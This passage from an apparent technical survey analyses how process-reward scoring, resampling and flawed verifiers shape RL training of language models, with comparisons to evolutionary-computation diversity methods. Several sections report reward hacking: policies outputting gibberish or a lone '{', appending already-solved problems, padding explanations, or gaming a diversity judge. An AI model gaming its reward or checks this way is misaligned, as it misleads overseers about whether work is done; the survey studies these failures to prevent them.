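But correcting with importance weights isn't always worthwhile. *Informed Masking* (2026) trained diffusion language models, which write by filling in hidden words, and favoured certain words when choosing which to hide. Across four comparisons, accuracy with and without importance weights differed by at most 1.1 points. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues that a mild bias can do less harm than the variance from the weights, which compounds over the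 tokens of a long text. Accepting the bias is reasonable if it is small or has no consistent direction, but it accumulates if a PRM underrates the same correct method in every group.

### Ten rounds of selection

The simplest way to learn from a resampled group is to fit the policy to it, so that the policy's new probabilities match the group's proportions. If p_i is the share of method i, one round changes it to

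$$p_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

The table shows the three methods over ten rounds with constant selection factors. In the last column, a sound verifier removes every wrong rollout before the fit.

| Rounds | Recognised right | Underrated right | Overrated wrong | Underrated method's share of right answers, with sound check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
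| 1 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.0006% | 99.4% | 0.1% |

Without a check, the success rate falls from 40% to 0.6%. Each selection gives the wrong method only 1.5 times as many copies as the recognised one, but over ten selections this compounds to a factor of about 58.

With the check, every answer is right after the first round, so accuracy doesn't reveal the damage. The frequency of the underrated method relative to the recognised one still halves in each round. If some problems can be solved only by the underrated method, the policy gradually loses the ability to solve them.

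Ratio weighting stops a PRM from rewarding the same opening again at every checkpoint of one rollout, but the same error recurs in the next training round, when new rollouts are scored from the beginning.

The example exaggerates how fast the policy changes, since a real update moves it only part of the way towards the group. GRPO also learns from failures, so with a sound verifier it makes the wrong method less likely. PATR, TSR and ARRoL use the score mainly to steer rollouts, so their main risk under a sound verifier is the loss shown in the last column.

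### When stopped rollouts count as failures

A sound verifier protects against score errors only in rollouts that run to the end. PATR rewards stopped branches by their outcome, so a branch that would have succeeded if it had continued usually counts as a failure.

If the system stops a prefix of true value V with probability d, and stopped rollouts get a reward of 0, the prefix's average reward is

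$$(1-d)\,V$$

In the opening arithmetic example, the prefix that adds first has a true value of 0.9, while the other seven average 0.4. If the system stopped that prefix more than 56% of the time and counted each stop as a failure, the prefix's average reward would fall below that of the others, and the policy would tend to learn to avoid its best opening. If the system instead dropped stopped prefixes from the update, the policy would only miss a chance to reinforce that opening.

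Importance weights don't solve this, because the reward itself is wrong. TSR and ARRoL avoid the problem by leaving removed rollouts out of the update. PATR did better when it included its stopped branches, perhaps because most of them were real failures. The system would have to finish some of those branches to check.

### When the reward has the same flaw

A wrong method that the PRM overrates becomes more common when it is also rewarded. This happens if the PRM's score is also the reward, or if the verifier accepts the same bad answers that the PRM scores highly. If the score determines both how many copies are made and how strongly the policy fits each copy, it counts twice. In the three-method example, the wrong method would then reach 99% in five rounds instead of nine.

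Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems without resampling, using a PRM as the only reward. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning when trained with the Skywork PRM, while the Qwen PRM led it to write very short texts that avoided mistakes by containing almost nothing. The researchers attribute about 43% of the gain in score to changes in style.

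Two other papers report similar exploits. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on the scores of a supervised PRM learned to write empty or nonsensical answers. With a PRM trained without step labels, exploitation began substantially later, and the policy stopped after a single reasoning step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), PRMs that write out their judgement gave the policy perfect rewards within 50 to 100 steps. The policy had learned to attempt the problem, fail, and then add a different, already solved problem.

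Such failures can be avoided. *ScalePRM* required responses to give only one answer, with nothing after it. Under those rules, one version of training on PRM rewards outperformed training on checks against the known answers. A PRM can provide useful information that a check of the final answer lacks, provided the policy has no easier way to get a high score.

### Replicator dynamics

The formula for the ten rounds is a form of *replicator dynamics*, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Types with above-average fitness become more common, and the others become rarer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to GRPO by sorting a policy's answers into a small number of recurring methods.

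In their model, the push that a method receives is its share of the group multiplied by its advantage. Right methods all have the same advantage, so the most common one grows fastest. If y_i is a method's share of the right answers, it changes at the rate

$$\dot y_i = \kappa\,y_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j y_j^2\Big)$$

where κ is positive when the verifier is informative. If two right methods have shares of 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.52, so the first grows and the second shrinks. Eventually one method supplies all the right answers. This happens with a perfect verifier and no resampling.

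Resampling can change which method is more common. With selection factors of 1 and 0.5, the underrated method grows faster only if it starts with more than two thirds of the right answers. It can therefore still gain ground under GRPO, unlike in the ten-round example, where it loses ground however common it is at the start. If the two methods had equal shares and equal scores, chance would decide which one takes over, whereas a shared score error would favour the same one every time.

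Rad and colleagues also analyse mistakes by the verifier. Let J be 1 minus its false-positive rate minus its false-negative rate. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Gupta and Joshi explain why it matters: subtracting the group average removes the reward that all answers receive by mistake, and leaves a signal proportional to J. In the simplest version of the model by Rad and colleagues, the share of wrong answers p changes at the rate

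$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors by the verifier only slow this down. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificial noise in the rewards, accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

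This result assumes independent errors, meaning that the verifier accepts every kind of wrong answer at the same rate. Suppose instead that it accepts all right answers and all mock programs and rejects everything else, and that the policy writes 40% right answers, 5% mock programs and 55% other wrong answers. The false-positive rate is 5/60, so J is 0.92. As training removes the answers that the verifier rejects, mock programs make up more of the remaining errors. Once they are the only errors left, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that neither J nor the overall error rate reliably predicts whether systematic errors delay training, limit it or make it collapse.

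Resampling makes it easier for such a method to take over. In the GRPO model, if the verifier always accepts both a wrong method and a right one, the wrong method grows faster only if it is more common. If resampling gives the wrong method three times the selection factor of the right one, it only needs to be more than a third as common to grow faster.

### Experiments with flawed verifiers

A flawed verifier can weaken the trained policy even when rollouts are sampled independently. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several verifiers for mathematics. Rule-based verifiers were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers because of differences in format. Adding a small language model to recheck the rejected answers raised the trained policy's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to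 57.3%.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but it did worse in RL. After about 450 training iterations, the training rewards rose sharply, but the scores from GPT-4o, which served as a separate judge, did not. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct.

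Huang and colleagues built this verifier from a model that was also easy to fool with such tricks when they tested it directly, yet the policy never exploited that model in training. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the weakness. If so, a PRM with the same weakness could make resampling more dangerous, because resampling would multiply the first few exploits that the policy stumbled on. Another verifier, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

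Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task in which the exploit was easy to find. A small model had to replace a series of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. The model began with a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers on test problems, but only 2.2% were right. (The match with the 99.4% in the ten-round example is a coincidence.)

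The outcome can depend on how common the exploit is at the start. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of wrong answers among those the verifier accepted. At 10%, correctness improved along with reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. If resampling gave accepted wrong answers three times the selection factor of right answers, a share of 10% would become 25% in the group the policy learns from, and 30% would become 56%. Resampling could therefore turn a harmless verifier error into a harmful one, although Moya and colleagues did not test resampling.

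*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the true reward of every rollout, which is rarely possible. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against various flawed verifiers. The model's task was to explain the decisions of access-control rules by naming the features of a request that mattered, such as the user's role. Because the rules are programs, the researchers could compute exactly which features determined each decision.

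One verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant extras. Its reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late explanation, the model named eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to an average of 0.871. With a verifier that checked only the final decision, all rollouts soon got the maximum reward, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

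Errors that preserved the ranking did no harm. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 21% for the verifier that the model exploited by adding features, and 3% for one that only confused some similar features. Training with the second verifier reached a true reward of 0.844, compared with 0.838 for the exact reward and the same random seed. This audit and a short pilot run predicted the type of failure, but the size of the damage did not replicate across other models and setups. A similar audit of a PRM could compare pairs of prefixes whose true values are estimated from sampled continuations.

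Real test suites can be less harmful than these artificial verifiers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models with tests that let some faulty programs pass. The share of reward going to false positives didn't grow in any family, which agrees with the prediction for a positive J, but it fell in only one, and only slightly. In one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to real bugs. These were concentrated in certain tasks, so an average over all tasks would have hidden them.

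### Diversity loss in ordinary RL

GRPO already favours the most common correct method, so a loss of variety after training with resampling isn't necessarily due to resampling. Researchers often measure variety with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 also counts problems that the policy solves only rarely.

Training can lower Pass@256 even when the policy samples its rollouts independently. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average Pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In another comparison, GRPO raised Pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered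 Pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. On AIME 2025, Pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two of the 30 problems. If a method that steers rollouts also lowers Pass@256, the drop would have to be larger than these before it could be attributed to the method's scores.

Chen and colleagues trace the decline to continued training on problems that the policy can already solve. If its success rate on a problem is one in eight, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Further updates can't raise Pass@256 on that problem, but they still concentrate the policy on the methods it already uses most and can lower Pass@256 on other problems. When the team updated only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, Pass@256 rose above that of the untrained model on difficult benchmarks. Normal training made some problems solvable that the untrained model never solved, but it made a larger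 number of previously solvable problems unsolvable.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove a similar result in a toy model where each reasoning step is a move through a tree. Some correct paths contain only common steps, and others include a rare one. Even if answers are checked perfectly, enough training makes the probability of any correct path with a rare step arbitrarily small. They also show that selection with a PRM favours common paths, because those succeed on more problems. In their model, resampling would therefore favour common paths, as the policy update does, even if the PRM estimated success rates correctly. Skipping easy problems and penalising drift from the original model help preserve rare paths.

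Steering does not have to make the loss worse. DEEP-GRPO, which restarts failed rollouts, raised Pass@128 on school-level problems where GRPO lowered it. Extra attempts to rescue failed rollouts add successes on the problems where Chen and colleagues found updates useful.

### What can limit the damage

An *audit* checks some of the accepted answers with a more reliable method, such as a human expert or a more complete test suite. Moya and colleagues prove that some check of this kind is necessary, because no analysis of the training records alone can reliably detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The verifier gives the same rewards whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so the records look the same in both cases.

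The correction uses the audits to find the direction in which the update makes known errors more likely, then pushes the opposite way without slowing the growth in accepted answers. On the digit task, it raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% with every accepted answer audited, and to 95.2% with a quarter audited. Those audits were always right, and the exploit was common from the start. Rare exploits are harder to catch: if one accepted answer in 1,000 is an exploit, a random audit of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one. In a system with resampling, it makes sense to audit the most-copied prefixes first, since overrated prefixes are concentrated among them.

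Auditing accepted answers can't reveal good methods that selection has removed, so finding them requires finishing some of the rollouts the system would have stopped. The system could, for example, finish a random tenth of these, give each one ten times the usual weight and leave the other stopped rollouts out of the update. On average, this gives underrated prefixes the correct credit and removes the false failures, although the large weights add noise.

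Separate judges are useful if they make different mistakes from the PRM and the verifier. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, which exposed the exploit as soon as the two rewards diverged. GPT-4o's verdicts did not enter the reward, so training did not favor answers that fooled it. A judge that resembles the verifier offers less protection because the two are likely to accept many of the same wrong answers.

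Refreshing the PRM with recent rollouts addresses outdated scores, but it can preserve old mistakes if the new training data come only from prefixes that survived selection. If a prefix always scores too low, resampling drops it before it finishes, so the training data never include a success from it. If a flawed verifier supplies the labels, the PRM will learn the verifier's mistakes, and resampling will then favour wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A few independent rollouts in every group would give the PRM a less selective sample, but their labels would still need audits.

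### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies both the PRM's errors and the strength of resampling during training, and no direct test of the combination seems to have been published. Li and colleagues varied PATR's selection without adding errors to its scores. Djuhera and colleagues varied TSR's noise and beam width separately, and the noise was independent. The work on flawed verifiers used no resampling.

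A direct test would add a known shared error to the PRM, such as a bonus for one recognisable wrong method and a penalty for one right method. It would train policies with no, weak and strong resampling, using the same number of generated tokens for each. It would run every setting with a sound verifier and again with one that accepts the wrong method. If score errors reach the policy as the gradient implies, stronger resampling should make the penalised method disappear faster even with the sound verifier, while the wrong method should spread only with the flawed verifier.

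## What evolutionary computation shows about keeping diversity

Researchers in evolutionary computation encountered the loss of diversity long before anyone resampled language model rollouts. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the fitter ones and randomly changes the copies. In these terms, a prefix is an individual, its score is its fitness, resampling is selection, and the continuation that the policy samples is a mutation. Each round of resampling is one generation. If selection is too strong, near-copies of one individual fill the population before the algorithm has explored the alternatives, a problem called premature convergence.

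### How fast one individual takes over

Rudolph defines the *takeover time* of a selection method as the expected number of rounds until copies of the best individual fill the whole population, starting from a single copy. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, estimate it for tournament selection, which fills each place by picking s individuals at random and copying the fittest of them. A tournament misses the best individual only if all s entrants are others. If the others make up a share Q of the population, their share in the next round is therefore Q^s. For a population of n, the time until only one of the others is left is approximately

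$$t^* = \frac{\ln n + \ln(\ln n)}{\ln s}$$

With 64 individuals, the numerator is 5.6, so takeover takes about eight generations with tournaments of two and about four with tournaments of four. With eight individuals and tournaments of two, it also takes about four generations.

When selection is proportional to fitness, the time the best individual's copies take to fill the population depends on how far apart the fitness values are. If one of 64 individuals has a fitness of 0.9 and the other 63 have 0.1, it takes only about four generations. If the 64 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's estimate is about 265 generations, because selection weakens as the low values disappear and the rest become similar. Chance would remove the variety sooner than that, since a population loses variety even when all fitness values are equal. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic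 algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) measures this effect separately.

The "best" individual in these formulas is the one with the highest fitness, so an overrated prefix takes over as quickly as a good one with the same score. Tournament results also depend only on the ranking of scores, so a prefix that the PRM overrates by 0.01 can win as many tournaments as one it overrates by 0.8.

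### Procedures that protect variety

Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, surveys the theory behind several ways to keep different kinds of individual alive:

- *Fitness sharing* divides an individual's fitness by the number of individuals like it. Each neighbour counts between 0 and 1, depending on how similar it is.
- *Clearing* sorts the population by fitness, lets the best few individuals in each neighbourhood keep their fitness, and sets the fitness of the rest to zero.
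- *Deterministic crowding* compares a new individual only with its own parent and replaces the parent if the new one is at least as fit. Every line of descent therefore survives.
- *Islands* are separate populations that evolve independently and occasionally exchange individuals.

*Novelty search* goes further and selects individuals for how different they are instead of for their fitness. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) defines novelty as the average distance between a description of an individual's behaviour and those of its nearest neighbours. Errors in the fitness can't affect novelty search, but it also can't select good solutions over bad ones.

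*MAP-Elites* combines the two aims. It divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells, called the archive, and tries to fill each cell with the best solution of that kind:

1. It picks parents at random from the archive, without regard to fitness.
2. It makes changed copies of them.
3. It measures each copy's fitness and behaviour.
4. It stores a copy if the matching cell is empty or holds a less fit solution.

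Fitness sharing is the easiest of these to apply to the opening arithmetic example. Suppose prefixes of the same kind count as identical and those of different kinds as unrelated. The two mock programs then split one score of 0.9, and the three correct subtractions split one score of 0.5. The prefix that adds first is the only one of its kind, so it keeps its full 0.3. It now gets 1.3 of the eight places on average instead of 0.6, and its chance of vanishing drops from 54% to 25%. Sharing doesn't correct the error in the score, and the mock programs get 3.8 places on average, slightly more than before. But while all four kinds survive, the mock programs' expected share of the next round doesn't depend on how many copies they have, so the error doesn't compound.

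### Which methods find both peaks

*Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration*, by Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues, analyses which mechanisms work on TwoMax, a test function with two peaks. An individual is a string of n zeros and ones, and its fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two peaks are the string of all ones and the string of all zeros, which are as far apart as possible.

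The basic algorithm keeps μ strings. At each step it copies one at random and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n. If the copy is at least as fit as the least fit string, it replaces that string. The table combines the team's theorems, as Sudholt adapts them, with later results on fitness sharing and clearing. The result for probabilistic crowding comes from *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018).

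| Mechanism | Population size | Chance of finding both peaks in a reasonable time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Well below n/log n | Approaches 0 as n grows |
| No exact duplicates | Well below √n | Approaches 0 |
| No two strings with equal fitness | Any polynomial in n | Approaches 0 |
| Probabilistic crowding | Any | Exponentially small |
| Deterministic crowding | Any polynomial in n | At least 1 − 2^(1−μ) |
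| Fitness sharing between individuals | 2 | Below one half |
| Fitness sharing between individuals | 3 or more | Certain |
| Fitness sharing between whole populations | 2 or more | Certain |
| Clearing with one winner per neighbourhood | At least n²/4 | Certain |

Without a mechanism for keeping diversity, the population usually reaches the peak of one slope first, and copies of that peak then replace everything on the other slope. Banning exact duplicates changes little, because strings one bit away from the peak are still fitter than anything halfway up the other slope and take over instead. Checking for duplicate rollouts has the same weakness, because copies of a prefix become different texts within a few words but continue the same approach.

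Banning equal fitness values also fails, because a new string replaces any existing string of the same fitness, even one on the other slope. Once one slope has reached its peak, it easily produces strings of lower fitness, since almost any change to the peak string lowers fitness. The other slope depends on rarer changes that raise fitness, so its strings are usually the ones replaced.

Deterministic crowding preserves diversity because the μ lines of descent never compete. Each line is equally likely to reach either of the two peaks, so the chance that eight lines reach both is 127 in 128. Probabilistic crowding also compares child with parent, but draws the survivor in proportion to fitness. If their fitness values are 70 and 71, the fitter one survives only 50.4% of the time, and the population's fitness hardly improves. Resampling in proportion to PRM scores selects just as weakly when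 the scores are nearly equal.

Fitness sharing can go wrong when many new individuals arrive at once. Sudholt describes a population that holds two copies of one peak and then produces several more copies along with two slightly different strings. The copies share their fitness, so the two inferior strings score higher and the population loses the peak. Resampling also replaces many individuals at once, so a system that used fitness sharing would have to prevent the penalty for similarity from removing its best approach.

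For strings of 100 bits, the guarantee for clearing requires a population of 2,500, although a smaller one might do, while sharing needs only three individuals. Sharing can work with so few because it measures distance by comparing the number of ones in each string, which separates the two slopes perfectly, but no such measure exists for approaches to a maths problem.

### Copying rarely can beat both extremes

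Islands have an advantage that TwoMax doesn't test. Sudholt's survey describes a problem that Lässig and Sudholt built from a series of blocks that must be solved in order. In each block, a solution can collect leading ones or leading zeros. Both raise fitness equally at first, but adding zeros soon stops helping, and by then switching to ones would require many simultaneous changes.

An independent run chooses correctly in each block about half the time, so it gets all ten blocks right about once in 1,024 attempts. One large population does no better, because chance leads all its members to the same choice. Islands that exchange individuals at suitable intervals solve the problem quickly with high probability. If eight islands choose independently and the correct choice spreads to all of them after each block, there is a 96% chance that each of the ten blocks has at least one island that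 chooses correctly.

Independent rollouts can't build on each other's good choices, and frequent resampling spreads early choices before their consequences are visible. This example favours copying at longer intervals, once good and bad choices receive different scores. This works only if the scores eventually differ, and they don't for a mock program that the PRM rates at 0.9 until the last step.

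### When the archive keeps lucky solutions

TwoMax gives every string its exact fitness, but in many applications the same solution gets a different result each time, as when a robot starts from slightly different positions. MAP-Elites measures each new solution only once, so a solution can take a cell with a lucky result and keep it until another solution gets a higher one. Flageat and Cully write that the final archive can consist mostly of lucky solutions that perform worse than their recorded results.

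The excess grows with the number of solutions that compete for a cell, just as the error in the highest PRM score grows with the number of scores compared, and a long search can try thousands. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an example from a simulated hopping robot. MAP-Elites had a significantly higher total score than one of the paper's own methods, but its solutions performed worse on replay than the archive had recorded.

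As with PRM scores, unequal noise makes the problem worse, because erratic solutions produce more of the highest results. Flageat and Cully therefore separate the goal of estimating a solution's average fitness from the goal of favouring solutions that behave consistently. Noise also affects the measured behaviour, so a solution can end up in the wrong cell.

The simplest fix is to measure every new solution N times and store the average, but this multiplies the computation by N even for clearly poor solutions. *Adaptive sampling* is more selective. It drops unpromising new solutions early and measures a cell's current solution again each time a new one competes for its place. It also keeps several solutions per cell, so that a replacement is ready when a solution that scored well by luck loses its place. But these steps have to happen one after another, so the method is slow on hardware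 built for parallel work.

Flageat and Cully introduced *Archive-sampling*, which re-measures the entire archive in every generation, so the number of measurements grows with the archive. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) avoids this by re-measuring only as many solutions as the budget allows. It chooses solutions near the top of each cell more often because they are most likely to influence the search.

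*Deep-Grid* avoids repeated measurements. Each cell holds a small group of solutions, any of which can become a parent or be replaced by a newcomer, so a solution with a lucky score does not keep its place permanently. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) reports that the method was faster than methods based on repeated sampling and competitive in quality. Its main drawback, according to Flageat and Cully, is that it struggles to converge on the top performers because it does not protect the best solution. The 2020 paper tested the method with the same noise for every solution and left solution-dependent noise to future work.

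For rollouts, these repairs mean checking a prefix again before copying it many times. Rescoring it with an ordinary PRM is useless because the PRM returns the same number. Sampling a few continuations and scoring them with the verifier is more informative. For a mock program with a true value of 0.1, four continuations produce at most one success 95% of the time. For a prefix whose true value matched its score of 0.9, this would happen only 0.4% of the time. Checking the top two prefixes this way takes eight continuations, about as many as the whole group in the example, so it makes sense only before a decision that affects many copies.

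### What variety can do about a shared error

Repeated measurement averages out independent errors but leaves a shared error unchanged. Continuations can expose a PRM's shared error because the verifier provides a separate check, but not an error that the verifier shares.

Variety limits a shared error differently, by restricting how many places one kind of prefix can take. The table compares four rules for one selection in the arithmetic example. The last rule gives each of the four kinds two places, much as MAP-Elites picks parents equally often from each of its cells.

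| Rule for filling eight places | Places for mock programs | Places for adding first | Right answers | Right answers if the scores were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Proportional to score | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Fitness sharing | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Equal places for each kind | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Giving each kind an equal number of places stops the score from affecting the choice between kinds, whether the score is right or wrong. Fitness sharing keeps most of the score's influence, and its benefit appears over several rounds. If the system applies the full score in each round, three rounds of proportional selection lower the average number of right answers to 2.0 in a large set with these proportions. With sharing, the average stays at 3.3 as long as every kind survives.

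Both rules work only if the error is confined to one kind of prefix and the similarity measure distinguishes that kind from the others. Suppose the PRM overrates long text instead. Then the longest version of each kind wins, and an archive with four different approaches contains four padded solutions. Preserving variety also means keeping places for bad approaches, such as the subtraction with a slip. It keeps good alternatives available for the verifier to find, but doesn't show which approaches are good.

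### Branching towards different continuations

Several methods for training language models apply these ideas directly. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LATR, which uses differences between texts, without any PRM, to select which rollouts to continue. LATR starts with one rollout and adds a branch wherever the policy gives another token a probability close to that of the most likely token. After a fixed number of further tokens, it removes the branch if its text is too similar to its parent's. Once there are enough branches, the policy finishes them by ordinary sampling.

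On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 65.9% to 70.9% with GRPO and from 70.7% to 74.7% with DAPO. Controls with DAPO show that comparing the texts contributed to the gain. Removing the same share of branches at random gave 72.5%, and removing none gave 71.0%. Random branching gave 69.6%, below ordinary sampling, because it forced the policy into very improbable text.

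Generating 16 ordinary rollouts and keeping the eight most different ones raised GRPO's result to 68.7% but lowered DAPO's to 68.5%. Xing and colleagues explain that the most unusual rollouts tend to be improbable, so selecting them moves the training data away from what the policy usually generates. LATR has a milder form of the same problem, and the team reduces LATR's share of the rollouts as training proceeds.

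It's less clear that LATR produces more approaches. Xing and colleagues report that the number of distinct final answers on Countdown rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per group of eight for the untrained model. But they count answers as distinct only if they evaluate to different numbers, and only one number is correct, so most of the extra variety consists of different mistakes. On four sets of maths problems, adding LATR to GRPO raised accuracy with one attempt by 2.3 to 4.3 points, but raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by only 0.6 to 0.8 points.

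### Rewarding rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, change the advantages instead of the rollouts. A language model sorts the rollouts for each problem into groups that use the same strategy. The update then multiplies each advantage by

$$w = \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

where f is the number of rollouts with that strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. This is close to fitness sharing.

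If a group contains three correct solutions that subtract, one correct solution that adds first, and four wrong mock programs, GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The three subtractions together therefore get three times as much credit as the solution that adds first. With α = 1, both strategies get the same total credit, which counteracts the replicator dynamics that let the most common correct method grow fastest.

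The weight also reduces the penalty for common wrong answers. The four programs get a total of −1 instead of −4, so their penalty falls from the same size as the total credit for right answers to half of it. Rare mistakes that the verifier accepts are a bigger concern. If it accepts a single mock program in a group, that program gets full weight while each common right answer gets a fraction. Uniqueness rewards could therefore help a rare exploit spread, though its advantage would shrink as it became more common.

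Hu and colleagues averaged the share of problems solved over budgets from 1 to 64 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, this average was 16.0% with the method and 11.6% with ordinary GRPO on AIME problems, and 13.8% compared with 11.2% on very hard maths questions. In physics and medicine the gain was less than one point. They also compared the model's solutions to 20 AIME problems with known human methods. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem it found all five methods, compared with two before training. But the baseline for this comparison was the untrained model, not one trained with ordinary GRPO.

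For agents, the relevant variety is in their behaviour. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the developer choose how to describe that behaviour, such as by how often the agent visits each location. A rollout earns extra credit if its description differs from those of the other rollouts in its group. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, rewarding variety in locations raised the diversity measure from 0.086 to 0.132 but lowered success from 91.6% to 90.5%. Rewarding variety in types of action lowered success to 86.8% with one formula and left it unchanged with another.

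The variety helped when conditions changed. Fu and colleagues tested the agent on tasks that have more than one solution. When they told it to avoid certain locations, its success rate was 85.4% with their method and 77.1% with the baseline. When they made locations unavailable instead, the rates were 85.4% and 77.9%. On the unmodified tasks, their method did slightly worse than the baseline, at 97.5% compared with 99.2%.

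Their formula adds the credit for being unusual to the advantage of every rollout, including failed ones. In a group of eight with one success, each failure has an advantage of −0.38. At the strength used in most experiments, a failure two standard deviations more unusual than average gets +0.60, which makes its advantage positive, so the update reinforces it. If all eight fail, this credit may be the only signal left. Hu and colleagues avoid reinforcing failures by multiplying instead of adding, which keeps a negative advantage negative.

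### Strategies or phrasings

All these methods need a measure of difference. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common measures capture differences in approach. Measures based on wording or text embeddings often disagreed with annotators about whether two correct solutions used the same approach. By these measures, a solution differed more from a reworded version of itself than from a solution that used a different method. The measures could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

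This is a problem for LATR because its edit distance counts changed tokens. LATR's advantage over random removal shows that the branches it keeps are useful for training, but they may be different wordings of the same method.

Lee and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several diversity rewards. They used GPT-5.2, which agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, to count the approaches among 16 correct solutions. DIVER, an existing method, rewards variety in wording or in equations. Three other versions used a smaller Qwen model to group solutions by approach during training and gave higher rewards to solutions in small groups. The table includes two of these three versions.

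| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 | Approaches, counted by GPT-5.2 | Approaches, counted by the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 | Not reported |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 | Not reported |
| Judge reward, 1/√f | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Judge reward, 1/f | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.49 | 1.71 |

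Every form of training reduced the number of approaches. DIVER kept its own measures of variety high, but 81% of the increase in varied wording came from solutions that used the same approach. Its version for equations did slightly better than GRPO in this test but worse with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Rewarding different approaches directly did worse than GRPO when GPT-5.2 was the judge, although the Qwen judge's scores changed little. The policy had learned to write solutions that only the judge in the training loop classified as different. It learned from this shared error in the diversity measure as it would from a flawed reward.

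These results cast doubt on whether Hu and colleagues' method preserves strategies, since it relies on a similar judge. They don't refute it, because Hu and colleagues used larger policies and judges and applied the weight differently. But their main evidence is the share of problems solved with many attempts, and that share can rise while the number of approaches falls, as it did in the table. To check whether strategies were preserved, an independent judge would have to compare their model with one trained by ordinary GRPO.

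Fu and colleagues' measure is harder to satisfy by changing only the wording, because it depends on where the agent goes. An agent could still satisfy it by making pointless detours, but successful runs grew only from 9.2 to 9.7 steps at the strength used in most of the experiments. The tests with blocked locations also show that at least some of the variety was real.

### Where the analogy breaks down

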